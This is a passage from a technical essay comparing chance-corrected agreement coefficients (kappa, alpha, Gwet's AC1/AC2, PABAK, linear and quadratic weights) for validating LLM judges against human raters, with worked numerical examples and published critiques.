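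| Judge's yes rate | 70% | 30% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The judge whose yes rate is 30 points from the person's gets twice the kappa of the judge whose rate is 10 points away. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 for the 10-point gap and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 for the 30-point gap. *Agreement between self-reported and general practitioner-reported chronic conditions among multimorbid patients* gives the general explanation that asymmetrical marginals lower chance agreement, which raises kappa.

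Alpha also rises, though by less, because the pooled share of yes moves from 65% to 45%, and a more even mix lowers alpha's chance agreement. The earlier table with the lenient judge separates this effect from that of the gap between the raters' yes rates. It has the same 60% agreement and 65% pooled share of yes as the table with similar yes rates here, so alpha and AC1 are identical for the two tables. Kappa is 0.20 for the lenient judge instead of 0.13, entirely because the raters' yes rates are further apart.

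Kappa can be defended here. If a judge says yes to 30% of responses and a person says yes to 60%, they can agree on at most 70 out of 100, which would give a kappa of only 0.44. Given those yes rates, 60 agreements is a fairly good result, 14 more than expected by chance. If the rates were similar, the raters could have agreed on 90, and 60 would be only six more than chance. But this defence takes the judge's yes rate as given, so alpha or Scott's pi remains the better choice when the judge is meant to replace the person.

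### Gwet's guessing model

Gwet responds to the first paradox by modeling chance agreement differently. AgreeStat's chapter on nominal ratings explains that a rater choosing at random could toss a fair coin or pick each label as often as they usually use it. Cohen's formula applies the rater's usual label frequencies to every item, while Gwet's model applies the fair coin, and only to items on which somebody guesses.

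Gwet derives AC1 in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of the same handbook. The starting point is an observation by Grove and colleagues in 1981 that doctors diagnose textbook cases with few errors and may guess on the others. Gwet therefore divides each rater's items into easy and hard ones, and the rater guesses on the hard ones. An item that is hard for the judge may be easy for the person. An agreement counts as chance if at least one of the two guessed, so

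p_e = P(guess) × P(agreement, given a guess)

The second factor is 1/q, the probability that a rater who picks among q labels with equal probability matches the other rater's label, whether the other rater knew the answer or also guessed.

P(guess) is harder because nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates it from the pooled shares of the labels. Pure guessing would spread the items evenly over the labels, and Gwet sets P(guess) to its maximum of 1 when the observed split is even. If all the ratings fall in one category, P(guess) is 0. In between,

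P(guess) = (sum over all categories k of pi_k × (1 - pi_k)) / (1 - 1/q)

where pi_k is the pooled share of category k. With two labels this is 4s(1 - s), the variance of a yes/no rating as a fraction of the largest variance it could have. Multiplying by 1/q turns the denominator into q - 1, which gives the formula for AC1's chance agreement.

For the skewed set, P(guess) is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.226, and p_e is half of that, 0.113. In an example from Gwet's chapter, two clinicians sort 100 back-pain patients into three syndromes and agree on 65 of them. The pooled shares are 65%, 19.5% and 15.5%, so P(guess) is 0.773 and p_e is a third of that, 0.258. AC1 is 0.53 and kappa is 0.32.

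The model also defines the quantity that AC1 estimates. Suppose raters know the answer on 80 of 100 items, guess on the 20 hard ones and agree by chance on 10 of those. Gwet removes the 10 chance agreements from the 100 items and divides the 80 real agreements by the remaining 90, which gives 0.889. Aickin, who proposed a similar model in 1990, kept all 100 items in the denominator, which gives 0.80. Gwet objects that Aickin's coefficient can't reach 1 if any item is hard.

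One of AC2's two main assumptions is that guesses are spread evenly over the labels. Grove and colleagues recommended using each rater's observed mix of labels instead. Gwet replies that if a rater thinks one category is more likely, choosing it isn't a random rating. That argument may not hold for LLM judges. A judge that can't tell whether a response is unsafe may well default to "safe", the common answer, and its agreements on such responses would still be luck.

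The other assumption is that an even split of labels is a sign of guessing. In the balanced set at the start, the labels split evenly because the responses were an even mix, but the estimate of P(guess) is 1, meaning that at least one rater guessed on every response. If that were true, the two raters would disagree on about half of the responses, but they disagreed on 10%.

### A judge that always says "safe"

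When a person flags 10 of 100 responses as unsafe, the judge that calls every response safe agrees with the person on 90. A judge that flags 10 responses, five of which the person also flagged, agrees on 90 too, but it catches half of the unsafe ones.

| | Always says "safe" | Flags 10, half of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | -0.05 | 0.45 |
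| Gwet's AC1 | 0.890 | 0.878 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that never labels anything unsafe, so a developer who chose between the two judges on AC1 would pick the useless one. With this judge, the pooled share of unsafe labels is 5% instead of 10%. That lowers the estimated guessing rate from 36% to 19%, so AC1 subtracts less for chance agreement.

Gwet argues that if all items land in one category, "the raters must know what they are doing". That is reasonable for two careful experts who examine a hundred healthy patients, but not for a judge that gives the same answer whatever it reads. Gwet's chapter defines a rating as nondeterministic if it has no apparent connection with the item's characteristics, and every rating from the constant judge meets that definition. All 90 agreements are therefore chance agreements and none are real. The quantity that AC1 is meant to estimate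 is then 0 / 10 = 0, so kappa's value of 0 is right by Gwet's own definition.

Kappa is exactly 0 for any judge that gives every item the same label, whatever the prevalence. Alpha is slightly below 0 because, like Scott's pi, it also falls when the two raters use "unsafe" at different rates.

### Unrelated ratings can have a high AC1

The constant judge is an extreme example of a more general objection to AC1. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's chance agreement for yes/no ratings, 2s(1 - s), is the probability that two unrelated raters who each say yes at rate s would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with an expected disagreement, so for a fixed observed agreement it rises as the labels become more skewed, whereas kappa falls.

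It also means that AC1 is generally not 0 when two raters' labels are unrelated. Two raters who each say yes to a random 6% of responses will agree on about 88.7% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.87. The skewed set had an AC1 of 0.89, so the person and the judge would have scored nearly as high if their answers had been unrelated. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) simulated raters who said yes with a probability of 20%, regardless of the item. Their average AC1 was 0.53, while a coefficient with Scott's chance model averaged -0.01.

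AC1 can be high even when the raters disagree as much as their label frequencies allow. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90 of 100 items and never reject the same item, so they agree on 80. Kappa is -0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Menzner and Leidner give a similar floor for ratings with many labels. Three annotators marked which of 31 types of bias appeared in each of four news sentences, and 20 of the types were never marked. Each type is a separate yes/no decision, so all three said no in most decisions. AC1 over all the decisions was 0.90, and it could not have been lower than 0.83 given how often the annotators used each label. Dropping the 20 unused types lowered AC1 to 0.65, while the coefficient with Scott's chance model stayed at 0.23. An LLM judge that applies a long checklist of rare faults would produce similar data.

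For these reasons, Vach and Gerke reject reading AC1 on the scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa. On that scale, the skewed set would have "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke also object to combining the two coefficients in one meta-analysis. Gwet had claimed that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but they reply that Gwet's simulations defined the true value using the same guessing model that underlies AC1, which favours AC1.

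AC1 can still be a valid description of raters who know most answers and guess at random on the rest. Menzner and Leidner conclude that zero means something different under each chance model. But most readers expect a chance-corrected coefficient to be zero for unrelated ratings, and AC1 lacks that property in skewed data, where researchers most often recommend it.

### The maximum-likelihood kappa

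In *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) accept the guessing model but question how well AC1 estimates it. They suppose that two raters always label easy items correctly and toss a coin on the hard ones, which make up a share r of the items. They find that AC1 is nearly unbiased when agreement is very high or near 50%, but biased in between.

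They then derive a replacement by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value of r that makes the observed data most probable. The two raters disagree only on hard items, and on half of those, so the best estimate of r is twice the observed rate of disagreement. Coin tosses also produce as many lucky agreements as disagreements. The estimated chance agreement is therefore equal to the observed disagreement, and the coefficient becomes

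(p_a - (1 - p_a)) / (1 - (1 - p_a)) = 2 - 1/p_a

For 90% agreement, the maximum-likelihood kappa is 0.889, the same figure we got by removing 10 lucky agreements from 100 items. AC1 is 0.887 for the skewed set and 0.80 for the balanced one. In the earlier cross-table, with 70% agreement and nearly balanced labels, AC1 is 0.41 and the maximum-likelihood kappa is 0.57. Under Gwet's own model, then, AC1 is accurate when labels are very skewed and too low when they are balanced.

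Westover and colleagues give the amount by which AC1 overstates chance agreement as r/2 - r²/2, and they write that it doesn't depend on the labels of the easy items. The formula is correct only if all the easy items have the same label. If they are evenly split, the pooled share of yes is 50% whatever r is, so AC1's chance agreement is 0.5 and the overstatement is (1 - r) / 2. When r is 0.2, the overstatement is 0.40, while their formula gives 0.08. Their main conclusion still holds, but the bias is larger for balanced labels than their formula implies.

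A more serious limitation of the maximum-likelihood kappa for validating judges is that it depends only on observed agreement. It is 0.889 for the balanced set, the skewed set, the judge that labels every response "safe" and the judge that catches half of the unsafe responses. With two labels, it is percentage agreement on a different scale, and it does not use the marginals, which reveal the constant judge.

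### PABAK

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, has the same limitation. To compute it, the analyst replaces the two agreement cells of the cross-table with their average, does the same for the two disagreement cells, and calculates Cohen's kappa on the result. For the skewed set, the average of 1 and 89 is 45, so the adjusted table matches that of the balanced set and PABAK is 0.80.

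Chance agreement in the adjusted table is always 0.5, so PABAK reduces to 2p_a - 1. For two labels, this is the same as the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. Gwet argues in an earlier edition of *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that a fixed chance agreement of 0.5 is sometimes too high for the data and makes the coefficient too low. In the guessing model, PABAK equals AC1 with P(guess) fixed at 1, so AC1 is never lower than PABAK.

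PABAK has a clear interpretation under the version of the model with two labels and coin-toss guesses. Raters who disagree on 10% of items probably guessed on about 20%, and 2p_a - 1 is the remaining 80%, on which nobody guessed. This is the quantity Aickin wanted. But the interpretation doesn't apply to a constant judge, which doesn't guess by coin toss. In the example above, the constant judge's PABAK is 0.80, as high as that of the judge that finds half of the unsafe responses.

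Removing the effect of prevalence also hides what share of the yes cases the judge finds, which a reader needs to know. A PABAK of 0.80 could come from a judge that finds 45 of 50 yes cases or from one that finds 1 of 6.

### The defence of kappa and alpha

Krippendorff denies that the low values are a paradox. In the guide to computing alpha, Krippendorff explains that alpha is 0 when observers cannot distinguish among the units they rate, or when they assign values drawn at random from the overall distribution. On this view, a reliability coefficient should indicate whether a judge's ratings distinguish between items, and they do not if the judge labels everything safe.

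Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) adds the statistical argument that data contain little information about reliability when the labels hardly vary. It proposes two measures of that information, comparable to the power of a statistical test, to be reported alongside alpha. If a person and a judge both call all 100 responses safe, observed agreement and AC1 are both 1, while kappa and alpha are undefined because their chance agreement is also 1. A judge that could never recognise an unsafe response would produce the same table, so an AC1 of 1 does not show whether this judge can recognise one.

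Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare because the data for that label are sparse. In the skewed set, suppose the judge changed its answer on four of the 100 responses, so that it found three of the person's six yes cases instead of one and raised three false alarms instead of five. Kappa would jump from 0.11 to 0.47, while AC1 would go from 0.89 to 0.93. AC1's stability is useful if the goal is a number that varies little between samples, but AC1 is stable because the few informative responses have very little influence on it.

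Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes a passage in which Krippendorff imagines two doctors who give 1,000 people the same test for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one person with the disease, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people. Kappa and alpha are just below 0. Krippendorff considers this justified and calls the test "totally unreliable" because the doctors never agree on a case of the disease.

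Gwet replies that a coefficient of agreement must be high for raters who strongly agree. Whether a test can detect a rare trait is a separate question that needs a different study design and the odds ratio. Gwet also gives the reverse example, in which the disease is very common. Each doctor finds one healthy person in 1,000, but not the same one, and they agree that the other 998 are ill. The coefficients are again near 0, although the doctors have correctly identified 998 patients.

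The reversed example is weaker than it looks, because swapping the labels cannot change kappa or alpha. Krippendorff's argument applies to it equally, since a test that came back positive for everybody would do as well. Gwet's use of "correctly" requires information that the two doctors' ratings don't contain. The odds ratio doesn't support the original test either, since it is 0 in the doctors' table and unrelated ratings would give 1.

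Gwet's point about the definition is stronger. The doctors agree on 99.8% of patients, and a reader who sees an "agreement coefficient" of 0 could easily conclude that they don't. Much of the dispute is about the name. Gwet wants to measure how often raters give the same answer for good reasons, while Krippendorff wants to measure how well their answers distinguish one item from another.

Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, side with Gwet and accuse Krippendorff of changing the definition of reliability. They report that the paradox persists in data that meet Krippendorff's own standard for adequate information. They also cite a controlled experiment and a simulation in which alpha's chance agreement fell as the task became harder, while AC1's rose. Raters who guess more should agree by chance more often, so alpha's chance agreement moved in the wrong direction, probably because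 guessing between two labels pulls their shares towards 50%, where alpha's chance agreement is lowest. But the shares can also be near 50% because half of the items deserve a yes, and neither coefficient separates the two cases.

The best case against kappa is that equally skilled raters can get different scores. Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who knew the correct label but reversed it 10% of the time. When the share of correct labels that were yes fell from 50% to 20%, the average coefficient with Scott's chance model fell from 0.63 to 0.52, while AC1 rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and PABAK stayed at 0.64.

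The same calculation with a prevalence of 2% gives a kappa of about 0.12, although the raters make no more mistakes than before. Each rater would say yes to 11.6% of items, but only 1.8% of items would be correct yes labels, so about five in six yes labels would be wrong. The drop in kappa is misleading for a developer who wants to know whether a judge's error rate has changed between two data sets, but 0.12 is appropriately low for one who plans to act on each response the judge flags.

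## Algebra: how linear and quadratic weights treat near misses

The coefficients described so far treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a complete disagreement. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let "disagreements of varying gravity" count for different amounts, and statisticians have since added weights to the other coefficients. Weights usually raise the coefficient, by an amount that depends on both the weights and the chance model.

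### Linear and quadratic weights

A weight is the credit, from 0 to 1, that a pair of scores earns. The weight matrix has a row for each score the person can give and a column for each score the judge can give. Exact matches lie on its diagonal and earn 1, while the two scores furthest apart earn 0. On a scale with q points, the usual weight for the scores k and l is

w_kl = 1 - (|k - l| / (q - 1))^a

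With a = 1 the weights are linear, and with a = 2 they are quadratic. The credit depends only on the distance between the scores, so a short table describes both matrices for a 1 to 5 scale:

| Distance | Cells in the matrix | Linear credit | Linear penalty | Quadratic credit | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
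| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, describes quadratic weights as lenient, and they do give more credit for every miss of one to three points. But they are harsher on large misses relative to small ones. A two-point miss costs twice as much as a one-point miss under linear weights and four times as much under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa responds only to these ratios, because it divides one average penalty by another.

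### How the weights enter each coefficient

Weighted observed agreement, p_a, is the average credit over all items. For weighted kappa, chance agreement is the average credit that the two raters would earn if each kept their own mix of scores but gave them out without regard to the items:

p_e = sum over all pairs of scores k and l of w_kl × p_Ak × p_Bl

where p_Ak and p_Bl are the shares of items to which rater A gives score k and rater B gives score l. The coefficient is again (p_a - p_e) / (1 - p_e), which equals one minus the observed average penalty divided by the expected one.

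AC2 has the same p_a but a different p_e:

p_e = T_w / (q(q - 1)) × (sum over all categories k of pi_k × (1 - pi_k))

Here pi_k is the pooled share of score k, and T_w is the sum of all the weights in the matrix. For the five-point scale, T_w is 5 + 8 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.25 = 15 with linear weights and 18.75 with quadratic weights. Without weights, T_w is 5 and the formula becomes the one for AC1.

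In Gwet's guessing model, weighting changes the average credit for a guess but not the estimate of how often raters guess. Two scores picked at random from a five-point scale match 20% of the time, but their average credit, T_w / q², is 0.60 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights.

Alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, so it needs a distance for each pair of scores instead of a credit. Krippendorff defines several:

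- The nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch.
- The interval distance is the squared difference between the scores. For two raters, alpha with this distance is Scott's pi with quadratic weights, plus the usual small-sample correction.
- The ordinal distance is the squared difference between ranks. The analyst lines up all the ratings from lowest to highest, gives tied ratings their average rank, and compares the ranks.

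In Krippendorff's example with four observers and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 with the interval distance.

### A skewed table of 1 to 5 scores

Suppose that a person and an LLM judge score 100 responses from 1 to 5, and neither ever gives a 1 or a 2:

| | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
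| Human: 4 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| Human: 5 | 0 | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| Total | 3 | 19 | 78 | 100 |

The two raters match on 82 responses and differ by one point on the other 18. Their score distributions are identical, so kappa and Scott's pi are equal. Unweighted chance agreement is 0.78² + 0.19² + 0.03² = 0.645, and kappa is (0.820 - 0.645) / 0.355 = 0.49.

With linear weights, the observed penalty is 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.0450. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the person's, the two would differ by one point on 30.78% of responses and by two points on 4.68%. The expected penalty is therefore 0.3078 × 0.25 + 0.0468 × 0.50 = 0.1004, and kappa is 1 - 0.0450 / 0.1004 = 0.55. With quadratic weights, the observed and expected penalties are 0.01125 and 0.0309, and kappa is 0.64.

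For AC1 and AC2, the sum of pi_k × (1 - pi_k) is 0.3546. Multiplying it by 5/20, 15/20 and 18.75/20 gives the three values of p_e in the table below. The table's last row shows the AC1 or AC2 of two raters who use each score as often as these two do but whose ratings are unrelated.

| | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.820 | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| p_e for kappa | 0.645 | 0.900 | 0.969 |
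| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| p_e for AC1 or AC2 | 0.089 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| AC1 or AC2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| AC1 or AC2 for unrelated ratings | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The ordinal alpha for the same data is 0.56. The 200 ratings include 6 ratings of 3, 38 of 4 and 156 of 5, with average ranks of 3.5, 25.5 and 122.5. The distance between two ratings is the squared difference between their average ranks, so it is 22² = 484 between a 3 and a 4 and 97² = 9,409 between a 4 and a 5, about 19 times as large. Sixteen of the 18 misses are between 4 and 5, which makes the average observed distance high, at 1,515. The expected distance is 3,474, and alpha is 1 - 1,515 / 3,474.

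The interval distance treats both kinds of miss alike and gives an alpha of 0.64, almost the same as quadratic kappa. At least one statistics package uses squared score differences by default for data the user has labeled ordinal. A published "ordinal alpha" for these 100 responses could therefore be either 0.56 or 0.64, depending on which distance the software used.

### The effect of the weights and the effect of the chance model

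Quadratic AC2 is twice as high as unweighted kappa for the same ratings, 0.98 against 0.49. The two coefficients differ in both their weights and their chance model. Adding quadratic weights alone raises kappa by 0.14 and Gwet's coefficient by 0.18. Switching from kappa's chance model to Gwet's adds 0.31 without weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. So about two thirds of the gap comes from the chance model.

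Weights can also raise some coefficients more than others. In an example from *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, five chance-corrected coefficients lie between 0.465 and 0.502 without weights. With weights, the version of kappa for several raters rises to 0.744 and AC2 to 0.822, and the gap between them grows from 0.026 to 0.079.

The gap can widen because AC2's chance agreement depends on how evenly the raters spread their scores over the categories, but not on which categories they use. Suppose a person and a judge each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5. They match on half the responses and differ by one point on the rest, so quadratic p_a is 0.969. Weighted kappa's p_e is also 0.969, because raters who use only two neighbouring scores are always close by chance, so kappa is 0. AC2's p_e is 0.9375 × 0.5 = 0.469, so AC2 is 0.94.

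If the coin decided between 1 and 5 instead, AC2's p_e would still be 0.469, but p_a would fall to 0.5 and AC2 to 0.06. AC2 keeps AC1's assumption that guesses are spread evenly over all categories. This is no more plausible for a judge that defaults to a 4 when unsure than for one that defaults to "safe".

AC1 can be high for unrelated ratings when one label is rare. AC2 can be high for unrelated ratings even when the scores are split evenly, as long as they are close together on the scale. In the skewed table, quadratic AC2 would be 0.95 for unrelated ratings and 1 for perfect agreement, so a judge's skill could raise it by only 0.05.

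### A judge that is always one point too generous

Suppose a person scores 100 responses, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 responses each, and a judge always gives one point more. The judge never matches the person, so p_a is 0 without weights, but it is 0.75 with linear weights and 0.9375 with quadratic weights.

If the judge's scores were unrelated to the person's, the average distance between them would be 1.5 points and the average squared distance 3.5. The actual distance is always 1, so linear kappa is 1 - 1/1.5 = 0.33 and quadratic kappa is 1 - 1/3.5 = 0.71. On Landis and Koch's scale for unweighted kappa, 0.71 would be "substantial" agreement, although the judge's score never matches the person's.

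For AC2, the pooled shares are 12.5% each for scores of 1 and 5 and 25% each for 2, 3 and 4, so the sum of pi_k × (1 - pi_k) is 0.781. Linear weights then give a p_e of 0.586 and an AC2 of 0.40, while quadratic weights give a p_e of 0.732 and an AC2 of 0.77. Interval alpha, which also uses pooled shares, is 0.67.

Another judge matches the person's score on 90 of the same 100 responses but gets the other ten badly wrong. It gives a 4 to five responses that the person scored 1, and a 1 to five that the person scored 4.

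| | Always one point too high | Right on 90, three points off on 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | -0.23 | 0.87 |
| Linear kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Linear AC2 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic AC2 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The generous judge scores higher than the judge with the large misses on quadratic kappa but lower on the other coefficients in the table, except Pearson's r, which the offset does not affect. Quadratic weights penalize a three-point miss as much as nine one-point misses, so the ten large misses count as 90 one-point misses, only slightly fewer than the generous judge's 100. The judge with the large misses also has a smaller expected penalty to divide by, which lowers its kappa.

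Quadratic kappa may rank the judges correctly. A developer who notices the offset can subtract a point from every score and match the human ratings exactly, but no such adjustment fixes a judge that occasionally rates a bad answer as good.

Quadratic kappa is usually higher than linear kappa, as it is for the generous judge. van Oest cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic kappa was higher in 19. Warrens (2012), in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, proves that it is always higher if every miss is by one point.

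The judge that is badly wrong on ten responses is an exception, which van Oest's analysis explains using the ratio of each distance's observed frequency to the frequency expected by chance. If this ratio falls steadily as the distance grows, the raters avoid large misses better than small ones, so raising the power a raises the coefficient. In the skewed table, the ratio is 0.58 for one-point misses and 0 for two-point misses. The judge with ten large misses makes no one-point or two-point misses, so its ratio rises with distance and more weight on large misses lowers its kappa.

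### Quadratic kappa as a correlation

Because quadratic weights square the distance between scores, quadratic kappa can be written in terms of means, variances and a covariance. Let d be the difference between the raters' average scores. The average squared difference between the person's and the judge's scores is

var(human) + var(judge) - 2 × cov(human, judge) + d²

If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the covariance would be 0 and the other terms would be the same. Quadratic kappa is one minus the ratio of these two quantities, so

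quadratic kappa = 2 × cov(human, judge) / (var(human) + var(judge) + d²)

This is the formula for the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin proposed for continuous measurements, with the variances and covariance calculated by dividing by the number of items. Pearson's r divides the same covariance by the product of the two standard deviations. Quadratic kappa is never further from zero than r, and the two are equal if the raters have the same mean and standard deviation, or if both coefficients are zero.

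In the skewed table the raters have identical marginals. Each variance is 0.2475 and the covariance is 0.1575, so r and quadratic kappa are both 0.64. For the generous judge, the variances and the covariance are all 1.25, so Pearson's r is 1. The offset d is 1, which lowers quadratic kappa from 1 to 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71.

Quadratic kappa is also close to an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the items. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, credits this interpretation to papers by Fleiss and Cohen in 1973 and by Schuster in 2004. The two measures correspond only when the sample is large, and Warrens (2014) addresses this limitation by working out exact relations.

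For the generous judge, the variance between items is 1.25, the variance between raters is 0.5 (estimated from two raters whose averages differ by one point), and there is no random error. The intraclass correlation is 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.5), or 0.71 again. In the skewed table, the variance between items is 0.1575, the raters have the same average, and random error contributes 0.09, so the intraclass correlation is 0.1575 / 0.2475, or 0.64.

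Quadratic kappa, like an intraclass correlation, depends on how varied the items are. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena study it in automated essay scoring, where it is the usual measure of how well a model reproduces human marks. In their smallest example, one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 2, 1 and 3. Quadratic kappa is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, it rises to 0.78.

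Doewes and colleagues attribute the rise to the longer rating scale. Going by the formula, the rise seems to come from the essays now being further apart in quality while the errors stayed the same size. By the same logic, a developer could raise a judge's quadratic kappa without improving the judge by adding very good and very bad answers to the test set.

Doewes and colleagues also give a graded version of the kappa paradox. Two raters agree on 99.8% of essays, nearly all of which get a 9, yet quadratic kappa is only 0.488. (Both figures fit 2,000 essays, not the 1,000 that the paper gives.) Kappa is low because the raters disagree on four of the five essays that either of them scored below 9. Doewes and colleagues point out that 0.488 is far below 0.70, the minimum that essay-scoring researchers commonly require of a model.

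### Agreement on the middle score

Warrens found a stranger property of quadratic kappa. The paper compares three tables of two raters' scores on a three-point scale, which differ only in how many items both raters gave the middle score (0, 21 or 71).

| Items that both raters score 2 | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 68% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
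| 71 | 84% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Adding items that both raters score 2 does not change the ratio of observed to expected squared differences. One rater gives equally many 1s and 3s, so this rater's average score is exactly 2. The added items therefore leave both sums of squared differences unchanged and only increase the number of items, which lowers the observed and expected averages by the same factor.

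Warrens proves that this happens for any scale with an odd number of points if one rater's scores are symmetrical around the middle. Warrens concludes that researchers who want to report a single index for an ordered scale should use linear kappa. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, uses two other tables from Warrens, in which the raters match on 3 of 30 items and on 20 of 30. Quadratic kappa is 0 for both tables, while quadratic AC2 is 0.15 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Klein thinks AC2 reflects the difference better.

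The correlation formula shows why kappa is 0. In both tables, rater B's average score is exactly 2 whether rater A scored the items 1, 2 or 3, so knowing A's score doesn't help predict whether B's will be high or low. Zero is a fair result if the judge is meant to tell better answers from worse ones.

The raters in the second table do tend to agree on which items are middling, though not on whether the others are better or worse. B gives a 2 in 17 of the 23 cases where A gives a 2, but in only one of the seven cases where A gives a 1 or a 3. Linear kappa (0.20) and unweighted kappa (0.32) reflect this agreement, but quadratic kappa does not. Validations of LLM judges can come close to this case if the human raters give most answers a 3 and give 1s and 5s about equally often.

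### Scale length and unused scores

van Oest's formula for a class of coefficients that includes weighted kappa and Scott's pi is

1 - (sum over all distances l of l^a × O_l) / (sum over all distances l of l^a × E_l)

where O_l and E_l are the observed and expected shares of pairs that are l points apart. The length of the scale, q - 1, has cancelled out. Adding scores that nobody uses therefore doesn't change weighted kappa. AC2 lies outside this class and, like AC1, depends on the number of categories that the analyst declares. For the skewed table, in which the raters used only 3, 4 and 5:

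| Declared scale | Quadratic kappa | Linear AC2 | Quadratic AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

A longer scale makes each one-point miss a smaller fraction of the largest possible miss. The quadratic penalty for a one-point miss is 0.25 with three declared scores, 0.0625 with five and 0.012 with ten. Kappa's expected penalty shrinks in the same proportion. AC2's expected penalty stays large because AC2 calculates chance agreement from guesses spread over the whole scale.

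This can happen by accident. Klein's Stata command takes the list of categories from the data unless the user supplies it, and Klein warns that the results may be wrong if some possible scores do not occur. For the skewed table, the default would give an AC2 of 0.93, while supplying all five scores from the judge's prompt would give 0.98.

Weighted kappa can be wrong unless the software calculates distances from the scores themselves. Klein notes that Stata's built-in command instead numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on. If nobody gives a 4 and the software leaves it out, a 3 and a 5 are treated as one point apart instead of two.

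Long scales also make a high AC2 easy to reach. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, AC2's chance agreement is at most 0.75, so the expected penalty is at least 0.25. A judge that misses every human score by exactly one point has an observed penalty of 0.0625, so its AC2 is at least 0.75, however the scores are distributed. The minimum for such a judge is 0.25 on a three-point scale and 0.94 on a ten-point scale, even though it never gives the same score as the human.

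Making a scale finer is different from adding scores that nobody uses. Doewes and colleagues trained models to predict essay marks, using data in which two people had marked each essay. They combined the two marks by taking the higher one, the mean or the sum, and compared the results. These are the values for one model and one essay question:

| Target score | Quadratic kappa | Linear kappa | Unweighted kappa |
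|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mark | 0.720 | 0.600 | 0.502 |
| Mean | 0.714 | 0.609 | 0.525 |
| Sum | 0.784 | 0.599 | 0.347 |

Quadratic kappa is highest for the sum, which has the longest scale. Unweighted kappa is lowest there because a model is less likely to match the exact score on a finer scale. Linear kappa hardly changes. For another question, the model reaches the minimum quadratic kappa of 0.70 only when the target is the sum; otherwise it gets 0.68.

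Doewes and colleagues conclude that a longer scale raises quadratic kappa, but length alone cannot do this, because the sum is exactly twice the mean and doubling every score leaves quadratic kappa unchanged. A likely reason for the difference is that rounding the means to whole marks lost information that the sums kept. Either way, two quadratic kappas are hard to compare if one judge used a 1 to 3 scale and the other a 1 to 10 scale.

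### Choosing weights for a rubric

AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data* advises researchers with purely ordinal ratings to use ordinal weights, because linear and quadratic weights subtract one score from another, and the difference may have no meaning. It gives no general method for choosing the best weights. On a five-point scale, the ordinal weights penalise misses of one to four points by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. These penalties lie between the linear and quadratic ones, and they give a kappa of 0.60 for the skewed table.

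The ordinal weights still penalize every one-point miss equally, wherever it falls on the scale. Krippendorff's ordinal distance does not, but its penalty for confusing a 4 with a 5 depends on how many 4s and 5s are in the sample, so the same mistake can receive a larger penalty in one validation than in another.

The choice should depend on what the scores are for. van Oest recommends a low power if even small disagreements are serious, a high power if only large ones matter, and linear weights if there is no clear reason to depart from them. Applied to rubrics for LLM judges, this suggests the following:

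- No weights are best if each level leads to a different action. If 1 means "block", 2 means "send to a person" and 3 means "publish", a one-point miss is a wrong decision. Unweighted coefficients are also right for labels with no order.
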